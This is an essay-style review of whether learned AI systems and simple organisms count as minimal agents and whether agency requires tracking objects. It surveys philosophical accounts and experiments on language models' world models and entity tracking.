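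| World | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese is on the right with probability 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Mouse slips the other way with probability 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A mouse that is after the cheese will switch to left in both altered worlds, provided it can find out about the change, for instance through repeated trials. On the slippery floor, it would set off to the left in order to slide to the right. A mouse that merely had a habit of going right would not switch in either world.

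A thermostat fails this test. If somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it together as an agent. They conclude the same about most game-playing systems trained by reward. If engineers reverse a system's controls after training ends, it will keep pressing left to move left, and will move right instead. Retraining would correct this, so the agent is the whole training process and generally not the finished system alone.

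Butlin disagrees, holding that the player remains an agent after its learning stops because its moves still result from learning that was sensitive to their consequences.

A language model with fixed weights can still adapt to what is in its prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how models pick up a new task this way from a few examples. Suppose a chat model gives instructions for running a heater, and somebody tells it that the heater now cools the room. If the model reversed its instructions, it would seem to pass the test that the thermostat fails. Kenton and colleagues point out that one can similarly inform a person of such a change by telling them.

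The causal definition does not mention objects, so it too conflicts with the premise that minimal agents must register them. A sceptic could accept the definition and still deny that most fully trained game-playing systems are agents, because they cannot adapt. But that objection has nothing to do with pattern extrapolation, and the sceptic would also have to accept that a system that kept learning was an agent.

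### Predicting behaviour and grading agency

An observer who takes Dennett's intentional stance judges a system only by its behaviour, so how the system learned does not matter. The observer attributes to the system goals and beliefs about its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever would achieve those goals if those beliefs were true. For example, a chess player may best predict a computer opponent's next move by supposing that it wants to capture a queen.

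This changes what it takes to register an object. Suppose the best way to predict a system's choices, however often the two cups change places, is to assume it believes the coin is under one particular cup. On Dennett's view, the system would then have that belief, even if it had learned to behave this way by extrapolating patterns. Dennett can therefore grant that agents must have beliefs about objects while denying that a system that behaves this way needs anything further to have them.

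The sceptic's best counterexample is a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a database of all possible exchanges. An observer could predict its replies by attributing beliefs to it, but it seems to have none. Millière and Buckner note that language models do not literally work like this, since they produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. The example still counts against judging by behaviour alone. A table with an entry for each of the million sequences of 20 possible swaps would give the right cup every time.

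Dung uses Dennett's stance only for the lowest level of agency. Above it, he grades systems on five separate dimensions.

| Dimension | What it measures | Where Dung finds at least a minimal degree |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking out and maintaining certain states | All living things; chess engines |
| Autonomy | Starting its own behaviour and relying on what it has learned | All animals; game players trained by reward |
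| Efficacy | Affecting the world without somebody else's help | All animals; goal-directed robots |
| Planning | Doing things now for the sake of later results | Intelligent animals such as scrub-jays; systems trained by reward |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Humans; perhaps intelligent animals |

A system can score high on some dimensions of agency and low on others. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lack efficacy but score highly on every other dimension. Dung says that one system has more agency than another, without qualification, only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one.

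Dung still holds that a system must have at least one goal to be an agent. A robot that chose its movements at random could start on its own and knock things over, but it would not be an agent because it would have no goal. On his account, a sufficiently complex pre-trained predictor does have a goal, so it is a very limited agent, even though it lacks autonomy and efficacy.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, also prefer to describe agency as a profile of capacities rather than a single scale. They list seven, including representation, expectation and learning, and see little reason to deny that even very simple systems are agents of a sort. One example is a sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system but swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. Another is a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room. They observe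 that people do not usually consider a system an agent if it only classifies or predicts.

On either view, failing to register objects would at most lower a system's score, so both reject the premise that registration is necessary. A sceptic can use one of Dung's own examples to challenge his verdict on predictors. Dung denies that a pocket calculator has the goal of calculating correctly, because it does not continuously seek out or maintain any state. A pre-trained predictor also turns an input into an output and stops, so if the calculator has no goal, it is hard to see why the predictor has one. The objection does not apply to a system that plays a whole game and recovers from setbacks.

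### Two verdicts on language models

Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They collect five conditions for representation from rival theories. An inner state must carry information about something, as smoke carries information about fire. It must help cause the system's behaviour. Its effects should resemble ordinary reasoning. Relations among such states should mirror relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Finally, evolution or a similar selection process should have given the state its role.

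They conclude that language models meet all five conditions, based largely on experiments in which researchers read information out of networks and alter it. They admit a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to some degree, but think language models meet them much more fully.

An old objection is that a model trained on text has never encountered the things the text is about. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representation does not need direct contact. A barometer can represent a coming storm even though the storm does not cause the reading; a fall in air pressure causes both.

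Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss a thought experiment by Bender and Koller (2020) about a highly intelligent octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus learns to imitate the islanders' messages, but then one islander invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus could not understand what a catapult is. Goldstein and Levinstein think the case is unclear, because a sufficiently capable octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, just as scientists do about things too small to see.

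A stronger sceptical objection to the selection condition is that pre-training favours inner states that help to predict text, so their function may be only to track text. Millière and Buckner share this doubt, but they cite Mollo and Millière (2025), who argue that later training on human preferences can give these states a function beyond tracking text, because it favours states that help the model give factually accurate answers. If that is right, reward training affects what a model represents as well as whether it has goals.

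Whether learned systems can act remains an open question, though some of their behaviour looks purposeful. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that an earlier version of ChatGPT tended to offer more as the proposer if it had already played the other role. Models that write and test software over many steps provide stronger evidence.

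Small changes in wording can make a model behave very differently, which is hard to reconcile with a settled goal. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious problem for the view that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two possible answers, without claiming to have established either. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or there may be one stable goal behind the varied behavior, such as pleasing the user.

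In reaching their positive verdict, they reject the premise that nothing supplies what pattern fitting leaves out, because they hold that training itself produces representations of the world. But a system can represent the world without registering objects. One of their main examples is a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. The network's activity reveals whether each square is black, white or empty, but it could represent all this without keeping track of any individual disc, just as a system can remember which side a coin was on when it went into a cup without following the cup.

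## Whether minimal agency requires tracking objects at all

Several accounts of agency that favour counting learned systems as agents do not mention objects, and neither do some that count far simpler things as agents. If those accounts are right, object registration is the wrong test for agency, because it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

The usual example is *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium that swims towards sugar. It swims roughly straight for a second or so, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. As it swims, it compares the sugar concentration around it with the concentration a few seconds earlier, and delays the next tumble if the concentration is rising. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) per second, and its runs last two seconds when the concentration is rising and one second when it is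 falling. After ten runs up the gradient and ten down, it will have swum 400 micrometres up and 200 down, so it ends up 200 micrometres further up the gradient without having chosen a direction.

To do this, the cell only needs to measure one quantity and remember it briefly. It does not single out any sugar molecule or treat the source of the sugar as a thing with a location. If somebody replaced a dissolving crumb with a fine tube that leaked sugar at the same rate, the cell would swim the same way.

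Many philosophers call bacteria agents. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, describe a bacterium climbing a sugar gradient as a widely accepted model case. AbuMusab, in *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents*, also treats bacteria as minimal agents, though not as social enough to hold a conversation. Fulda argues that if agency presupposes cognition, as the traditional view holds, bacteria must be either mere automata or full-blown thinkers. Neither description fits, because bacteria behave too adaptively to be mere automata and cannot respond to reasons in the open-ended way that thinkers do. Fulda instead defines agency as a capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities for action that an organism's surroundings offer.

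A sceptic might answer that the bacterium is no better a candidate than Pettit's sunflower, which copes with only one kind of change. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, gives some reason to doubt that simple organisms are so limited. He discusses two well-studied species, a single-celled alga that swims in response to light and a water flea that moves up and down in the water each day. Both use several kinds of sensory input to balance competing needs and reach what he calls the best overall place to be. He argues that they therefore don't fit the common view that each behaviour of a simple organism is a response to a single feature of its surroundings. He infers that balancing needs in this way is widespread among organisms of similar complexity, but two species are weak support for this, and neither is a bacterium. Still, the alga is a single cell, so balancing several needs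 evidently does not take a brain, and nothing in Pollon's description of it involves following an object.

### Burge on registration, perception and primitive agency

In Tyler Burge's terms, the bacterium "registers" sugar, and registration is a lesser capacity than perception. *Burge on Perception and Representation*, a report of one of his talks, describes registration as mere statistical co-variation between a state inside the organism and something outside it. The bottle robot must track objects in a way the bacterium does not, and that is much closer to what Burge calls perception.

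In *Perception*, Burge distinguishes perceiving from sensing and from the kind of representation that information theory describes. According to *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012), he holds that representations, unlike sensory states, can by their nature be correct or incorrect. Perception is the most basic kind of representation in his theory. On his view, as Schwarz summarises it in *Review of Tyler Burge*, a perceiving organism attributes properties to objects around it without needing language or knowledge of what makes something an object of the relevant kind.

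Perception, unlike registration, also has to work out which arrangement of objects produced an image. A small bottle nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image on the robot's camera, and in general infinitely many arrangements of solid things could produce any given flat image. A state that merely varied with the image could not distinguish between these arrangements. A perceptual system represents one of them as the actual one, and it can pick the wrong one.

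Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, calls a kind of action that does not require representation "primitive agency". Pollon reports that Burge extends it to single-celled organisms such as amoebae and paramecia, and thinks perception could emerge only because organisms were already acting on their surroundings to meet their needs. Burge works from examples, including swimming, eating and mating. The whole organism acts when a paramecium turns its body so that its gullet faces some food, but not when proteins pass through its membrane. Shivering and sneezing are also behaviour of the whole organism, but Burge does not normally count them as actions, because they do not come from its "central behavioral capacities".

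Pollon objects that Burge never explains what the central capacities of a single cell would be. In an animal with a central nervous system, they are roughly whatever that system controls. Pollon argues that on the straightforward biological readings of "central capacities", everything a paramecium does is action, and that adjusting those readings to fit Burge's examples brings back the mental representations Burge wanted to do without. If Pollon is right, Burge has not shown where action begins in the simplest organisms. But Pollon does not conclude that agents must perceive objects. He designed his own account to be neutral about whether agents represent anything, and it includes the alga.

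### Three conditions without objects

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde offer a more exact account, which Longin used as the bottom of his scale. They argue that three conditions are each necessary and together sufficient for agency.

The first condition is individuality, meaning that the system itself must determine where it ends and its environment begins. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A bacterium continually produces its own parts, including the membrane that encloses them, so its boundary does not depend on an observer. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every agent's identity had to come from an observer, that observer would be an agent who needed another observer, and so on without end. This regress shows that some agents must define themselves, but not that all must, because it would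 stop at a living engineer, who could then draw the boundary of a robot.

The next condition, interactional asymmetry, requires the system to be an active source of what happens between it and its environment. They first consider measuring this by the energy that the system spends, but a gliding bird spends very little of its own and is still acting. Statistical measures of influence do no better. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it follow almost the same path, and gravity dominates both. Their solution can be written like this:

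dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S) for a time T, where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, since the system and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. The third is asymmetrical because, for a limited time, the system's own state changes some of the conditions. The diver's muscles end contact with the ground, and gravity can then produce the rest of the movement. The person who falls did not change the conditions in this way.

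Their last condition, normativity, is that the system regulates these exchanges by its own norms. The tremors of Parkinson's disease start in the patient's own body, but they aren't actions because they serve no norm of the patient's. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth serves a norm of the kitten's, but the cat is the one acting. An agent can also fail to follow its norms, unlike a planet, which cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. A bacterium's norm comes from its fragility. It falls apart unless it keeps taking in energy, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad, whatever anyone else thinks.

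Object tracking is not among these conditions, and the bacterium meets all three. Barandiaran and colleagues say that people usually call robots agents because their parts hold together mechanically or because a designer judges their performance useful, and that neither reason establishes individuality in their sense. By this standard, List and Pettit's robot is not an agent, however well it registers bottles. This makes it hard to accept Longin's claim that every AI system meets the definition, or AbuMusab's suggestion that it could cover factory robot arms.

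### Language models and the three conditions

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the conditions to language models such as ChatGPT. They grant that if minds consist in drawing inferences from representations, it is hard to deny that these models are agents. But they prefer theories that tie the mind to a living or acting body.

They conclude that the models fail the individuality condition. A model depends on people and machines, rather than its own activity, to stay in existence. It is also unclear what the individual would be. It might be the text the network is processing, the fixed set of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing.

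The models also fail on normativity, because their standards come from a loss function and from rewards that other people chose, and nothing is at stake for a model if it does badly. As evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros say that models can find errors in their earlier output when a user asks them to, but never unprompted. That evidence is weak because, as they mention, developers now often build self-checking into "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But the argument about the origin of the standards does not depend on this evidence, since a model that checks its own work may still be applying a standard that it got from training.

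Barandiaran and Almendros reach a mixed verdict on asymmetry. A model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and then a fixed, though partly random, process determines its output. But each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so it changes the conditions under which it continues. They accept that memory, tools and planning routines increase this effect, but deny that such additions produce a genuine agent, because the other two conditions remain unmet.

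This supports the sceptic's conclusion about language models but not the sceptic's reason for it. A model that tracked objects perfectly would fail these conditions just as badly, and the bacterium meets them without tracking anything. Learning from data doesn't rule a system out either. Barandiaran and Almendros think that individuality and norms can also arise from a network of habits that sustains itself through action, as they believe happens in people. They do not say that a machine could never develop such a network.

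People who do not already connect agency with life will ask why an agent's norms must come from its need to sustain itself. Pettit allows designers to supply a robot's goals, and Butlin allows training to do so. A bottle robot that corrects its grip when a bottle slips is succeeding or failing at something, even though its survival does not depend on the bottle. Barandiaran and colleagues can explain why the bacterium's purpose is its own, but their explanation does not rule out purposes that originate elsewhere.

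### Unity of purpose

Shea does not mention objects either when he requires that an agent's goals cohere. The agent needs a fairly stable way to trade its goals off against each other. His example is a person at a buffet who wants to eat but also wants their friends' respect, and so eats less than they otherwise would. Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree and accepts that people are often incoherent.

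Pollon's alga seems to meet a simple version of the unity of purpose requirement, since it settles on one position that balances its needs. Unity of purpose is harder for the bottle robot to achieve without object registration. After setting a bottle upright, the robot must avoid knocking it over while reaching for a glass, so it has to keep some record of where the bottle is. Object registration can thus help an agent achieve unity of purpose when it has several things to deal with, though unity of purpose does not always require it.

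### Frames and attributions

All these accounts assume there is a fact about whether a given system is an agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that the answer depends on a frame of reference, a set of choices the observer has to make first. They start from the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues but count adaptivity separately, giving four conditions.

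The observer must choose where to draw the system's boundary. For a neural network that learns by reward, the boundary might enclose the whole network or only its last few layers. The observer must also choose which causal variables to consider when asking whether the system is the source of its actions, and decide which goals are meaningful. We could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. Behaviour alone cannot rule such goals out. If every outcome earns zero reward, for example, then any behaviour earns the maximum. The observer must also decide which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs may seem adaptive because its outputs vary, or it may seem never to change because the rule stays the same.

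In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that this makes agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system. They instead propose an objective requirement that the rules a system uses to transform its inputs must change as a result of its past activity. A thermostat fails this requirement because it always responds by the same rule.

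But their test is difficult to apply to a language model with fixed weights that picks up a new task from examples in its prompt. We could equally say that the examples changed the model's rule for answering or that the model applied one unchanging rule to a longer input. Abel and colleagues say a frame has to settle this sort of choice, so the objective test does not entirely avoid the problem. But they argue informally and leave open how to choose a good frame. A sceptic could adopt a frame in which only responses to particular objects count as adaptation, but would then need to explain why anyone else should adopt it.

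Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, go further and deny that agency is a property of individual systems. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that people attribute agency to one another and to machines in particular social settings, and that these attributions are connected to who is held responsible for what happens. They cite a study in which some people who talked to a chatbot came to regard it as an agent and others did not. They also warn that companies may benefit from calling their products agents, because this shifts blame onto the products.

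On this view, the sceptic and the defenders of AI agency both make the mistake of looking for agency inside the machine. Timaite and Castelle explain well why people disagree about chatbots, and their warning about blame would matter whichever account of agency is right. But attributing agency to a system does not explain what the system does. Bacteria swam towards sugar before anyone existed to call them agents, and whether a robot can find a fallen bottle does not depend on what its owners call it. If "agent" is purely a social status, we still need another word for whatever distinguishes the robot from the rock.

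### Purposes about particular things

The sceptic can accept that the bacterium is an agent and make a narrower claim. Perhaps some minimal agents don't need to register objects, but an agent that sets this particular bottle upright does, because its purpose concerns objects, whereas the bacterium's purpose concerns a condition, more sugar.

We can test this by trying to build a robot that works the way the bacterium does. Suppose it has a sensor whose signal gets stronger near fallen bottles. The robot moves whichever way the signal rises, and closes its gripper where the signal peaks. This works if there is one fallen bottle on the table. Now suppose there are two, 10 centimetres apart, and each adds 1/(1 + d²) to the signal, where d is its distance from the sensor in units of 10 centimetres.

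Signal at either bottle: 1/(1 + 0²) + 1/(1 + 1²) = 1.5

Signal midway between them: 1/(1 + 0.5²) + 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 1.6

The signal is strongest halfway between the two bottles, so the robot stops there and grips the air. A sharper sensor would separate the bottles, but the robot would still have no way to connect a reading with the bottle it had already begun to lift. It has to register objects to act on one bottle among several.

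The sceptic is right about the robot, but making only the narrower claim means giving up the idea that learned systems are not agents even in the thinnest sense. The narrower claim also doesn't apply to every learned system. One that keeps a building at a steady temperature pursues a condition, much as the bacterium does, so the claim doesn't cover it. The claim applies fully to a coding system that has to repair one file and leave an identical copy alone, because its purpose concerns a particular thing, though not a physical one.

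One way to make the requirement general again is to combine List and Pettit's account of agency with Burge's theory of representation. List and Pettit say that an agent must represent its surroundings. If Burge is right that representation begins with perception and that perceiving means attributing properties to objects, then every agent must pick out objects. The bacterium would not be a counterexample, because it would represent nothing and so would not be an agent.

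The combination is consistent, although Burge would reject its conclusion, since his primitive agents act without representing anything. Its weak point is his strict standard for representation. Pollon mentions that the philosopher Ruth Millikan finds at least an elementary kind of representation in single-celled organisms. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, 2023) distinguishes agents by their modelling of the environment, but a system meets this standard if it sorts its inputs into categories and uses the result in its next interaction. That may be too weak, since the paper allows that even a single electron might in principle qualify. But a standard could exclude electrons without requiring an agent to perceive objects such as bottles. If a state of the bacterium can represent, correctly or incorrectly, that sugar is increasing, then an agent can represent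 its surroundings without representing any object in them.

### The accounts compared

The table includes Longin's more demanding kind of agency for contrast. An asterisk marks a verdict inferred from an account rather than stated in it.

| Account | Is object registration required? | Bacterium | Thermostat | Bottle robot | Pre-trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longin (intermediate agency) | Yes | No* | No* | No* | No* |
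| List and Pettit | Only for purposes about objects* | Doubtful* | No* | Yes | Doubtful* |
| Dennett | Only if attributing it helps prediction* | Yes, if that helps prediction* | Yes, if that helps prediction* | Yes* | Yes, if that helps prediction* |
| Butlin | No* | No* | No* | Yes, if it learned by reward* | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | No* | Not by itself* | Not by itself | Only if it can still adapt* | Perhaps, if it adapts to its prompt* |
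| Burge (primitive agency) | No | Yes* | No* | Unclear* | No* |
| Barandiaran and colleagues; Barandiaran and Almendros | No* | Yes | No* | No* | No |
| Shea | Not in general* | To a low degree, if it represents anything* | To a low degree, if it represents anything* | Yes, if its goals cohere* | Doubtful* |
| Abel and colleagues | Depends on the frame* | Depends on the frame* | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame* | Depends on the frame* |
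| Timaite and Castelle | No* | Depends on how people treat it* | Depends on how people treat it* | Depends on how people treat it* | Depends on how people treat it* |

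## What experiments on language models show about tracking objects

An agent must register objects to act on one particular thing among several, so it matters whether training on data can produce that ability. Language models are a useful test because the sceptical claim is most plausible for systems trained to predict text. Researchers have checked whether these models track the things a text describes, both by asking them questions and by examining their internal activity.

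### Probes and causal interventions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process a text in a fixed series of layers. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers for every word, using the words before it. These numbers are the network's internal activity.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one piece of information from that activity. Suppose researchers have several thousand stories, each with a key somewhere in a room. They run the stories through the network, record its activity, and train the probe on the recordings, each labeled with the key's true location. They then test the probe on new stories. If its predictions are usually correct, the activity carries information about where the key is.

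A probe's success in finding the key's location proves little by itself. The words of the story determine where the key is, so almost any activity the story produces will contain some information about the location, and a powerful probe may compute the rest. Even if the network computed the location, it may not use the result. Millière and Buckner call this kind of evidence merely correlational. One safeguard is to run the same probe on an untrained network with random weights. If the probe does nearly as well there, training contributed little to its success.

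Causal interventions provide stronger evidence. Researchers change the network's internal activity and check whether its behaviour changes as it should if the network uses the supposed representation. Millière and Buckner give an example in which a model has to choose a singular or plural verb to match its subject. When researchers erased the information about whether the subject was singular or plural from the model's activity, the model got worse at choosing the verb. In the key story, researchers could alter the activity until the probe read "box" instead of "drawer". If the model then wrote that someone took the key out of the box, that would be good evidence that it was using the state the probe had found.

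### The Othello models

The best-known experiment of this kind is the Othello study that Goldstein and Levinstein rely on. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. One version of the model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games.

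After the model was trained on the random games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. It had not simply memorised games. When the researchers trained it without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. They also altered the model's activity so that the probe classified one square differently, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could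 produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. Memory of past games can't easily explain that result, because no game contained those boards.

Li and colleagues needed a fairly complex probe because a linear probe, which only adds up the numbers in the model's activity with fixed weights, was wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares. But in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe reached 99.6 per cent accuracy when they labelled the discs "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, rather than "black" and "white". The information had been there in a simple form, but the earlier linear probes missed it because they used the wrong labels. A probe's failure is therefore also only weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

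The model did not always rely on its representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler methods may be enough once most of the squares are full. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) accordingly say that the board representation explains only part of what the model does, and that it also uses a variety of unreliable shortcuts.

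The basic finding also holds in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and reported accuracies of up to 99 per cent in tests of whether the models had learned the layout of the board. But a model can record what is on each square without tracking any individual disc, so tests with movable objects are more relevant here.

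### Objects moved between boxes

Kim and Schuster (2023) designed the standard test of object tracking. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, used a version in which a text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes between 1 and 12 operations, such as moving an apple from one box to another. The model has to output what each box contains at the end. If no operation affects a box, the model can copy the original description, so the researchers score those cases separately.

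That precaution is important. According to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026), an influential 2021 study used a probe to read the states of objects from models' activity, but Kim and Schuster later found that most of the study's reported accuracy came from trivial cases. In Kim and Schuster's own test, models trained only on text failed completely, even with 175 billion weights. Only GPT-3.5, which had also been trained on a lot of computer code, showed any tracking. Among models with publicly available weights, Kim and colleagues found robust tracking only in those with at least 7 billion weights and very extensive training on code.

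Drożdż and Heilbron suspected that the format was the problem, because following numbered boxes is more like running a program than reading. They wrote short stories instead. In one, Anna puts a postcard into a box, moves a scarf from a basket to a drawer, finds a watch in the drawer and puts it into the box. The reader then has to say where one of the objects is. The stories had five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects in four places.

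The researchers gave the first four levels to 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each story. Their accuracy fell from 87 per cent at the simplest level to 65 per cent at the fourth when they had to name the place themselves, and from 89 to 76 per cent when they chose between two answers. A model's choice counted as correct if it gave a higher probability to a correct continuation, in which Anna takes the postcard out of the box, than to an incorrect one. A model with 70 million weights got 53.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Models from the same family reached human accuracy at 410 million weights and nearly 90 per cent at 12 billion. Two larger models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, were close to perfect at every level.

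To check that the models weren't guessing from where people usually keep things, such as keys in drawers, the researchers replaced the objects with invented words such as "kel", or with absurd items such as a volcano or justice. Accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points.

The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks, because a model has the whole story in its input when it answers. A model could also use a shortcut. In all the sample stories that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the correct answer is the last place the text says somebody put the object, so a model could find the last sentence in which somebody moves the postcard and copy the destination. It would have to connect the right place with the right object, but it would not need to update a record as the story went on. As Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge, one can't tell from the answers alone which method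 a model uses.

### Binding and the two pills

Other researchers have looked inside models to see how they connect objects with places, which is called binding. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) and later researchers found that models mark things by their order in the text. Given "The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1", a model attaches something like a "first" mark to the apple and its box, and a "second" to the peach and its box. When asked about Box 1, the model finds the "second" mark, looks back to the object that carries it, and copies the word "peach". Prakash and colleagues (2025) call this a lookback. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) found that models combine at least three binding mechanisms, and that the mixture varies with the context.

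Those studies covered only objects that stay in place. Tang and colleagues used texts in which objects are added to boxes, removed and moved between them. They tested whether a model keeps a running record of what is in every box or works out the contents of one box only when asked about it.

Researchers trained linear probes on the activity of CodeLlama, a model with 13 billion weights, at the last word of the question. One set of probes was trained to identify which box each object was in. For objects that the text had mentioned, their accuracy stayed below 30 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing. Another set was trained to identify only whether an object was in the box named in the question. These probes reached nearly 90 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model seems to gather the facts about one box at the end and keep no complete record of all the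 boxes.

As the Othello case showed, a failed linear probe is not convincing evidence by itself. But Tang and colleagues also worked out how the model handles removals, which let them predict mistakes nobody had tested for. When the text says "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model attaches a removal signal to the word "jar", which makes it less likely to list a jar in any box. A probe could also read the removal from the activity at the box number, but when the researchers erased the signal there, the model's answers did not change. When they erased it at the word "jar", the model listed the jar again. Probes are inconclusive because they can read information that the model doesn't use, as happened here at the box number.

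If a model applies removal to a word wherever it occurs, it should make mistakes when words and particular objects don't correspond one to one. The researchers wrote 300 texts for each of three such situations and tested CodeLlama and the larger Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion weights.

| What the text says | Correct answer | CodeLlama wrongly leaves the object out | Llama 3.1 wrongly leaves the object out |
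|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | The hat is still in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. | There is still a pill in Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| The peach is in Box 1. Remove it, then put it in Box 0. | The peach is in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The hat case is the least informative, because the instruction contains a mistake and a reader might assume the writer meant Box 3. The two pills are a much better test of whether a model tracks individuals because, like the two identical cups, they differ only in where they are. CodeLlama more often than not treated removing one pill as removing both. When the researchers erased the removal signal in the failed cases, the missing pill reappeared about three-quarters of the time, so the signal was the main cause of these failures.

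Llama 3.1 got the two pills right more than half the time, so it cannot be relying on the word alone. Tang and colleagues found signs of a separate mechanism specific to each box, but it was too weak to override the general one.

This partly supports the sceptic's suspicion that models learn the easiest solution in training. The standard box test never contains two objects of the same type, so a model that removes a word everywhere scores as well as one that removes the right object. But the models connected objects with boxes and usually followed changes correctly. They were unreliable mainly at distinguishing an individual object from others like it, which is one part of object registration.

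### Five cups and the limit on a single pass

Another reason a transformer may not keep a running record is that information moves only upwards through its layers. If the network updates a record at one word, it can use the updated record at a later word only in a higher layer. Nanda and colleagues point out that an Othello model that updated its board after every move would need as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, while their model had eight.

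Five cups make the limit precise. Suppose that cups A to E stand in a row and somebody rearranges them many times, describing each change. The system has to say where every cup ends up. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible arrangements, and the order of the changes matters:

Swap places 1 and 2, then places 2 and 3: A B C D E → B A C D E → B C A D E

Swap places 2 and 3, then places 1 and 2: A B C D E → A C B D E → C A B D E

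With two cups, it is enough to know whether the number of swaps is odd or even. With five, the order of the swaps can change the result, so counting how often each swap occurs is not enough.

Applying 1,000 changes one at a time takes 1,000 steps in a row. A faster method combines neighbouring pairs of changes in parallel. Each pair amounts to a single rearrangement, so eight changes become four, then two, then one, in three rounds. A thousand changes need ten rounds, and a million need 20. Drożdż and Heilbron report that Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found such parallel methods in transformers trained on sequences of these rearrangements. So transformers can learn to track state through a series of swaps, at least when researchers train them to do it.

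Even this method needs more rounds as the sequence gets longer, while a given transformer has a fixed number of layers. Computer scientists believe that no method could avoid this, for the following reason:

1. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve, in one pass, only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, if its units can check whether most of their inputs are on and the number of units does not grow too fast.
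2. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that tracking five shuffled objects is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹. Circuits for these problems may add layers as the input grows, but only slowly, as the method of combining neighbours does.
3. If a fixed transformer could track five cups through a sequence of any length, every problem in NC¹ would therefore also be in TC⁰, and the two classes would be the same.

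The argument assumes that the two classes are different, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved. It does not work for four cups or fewer, because known methods can track that many with a fixed number of layers.

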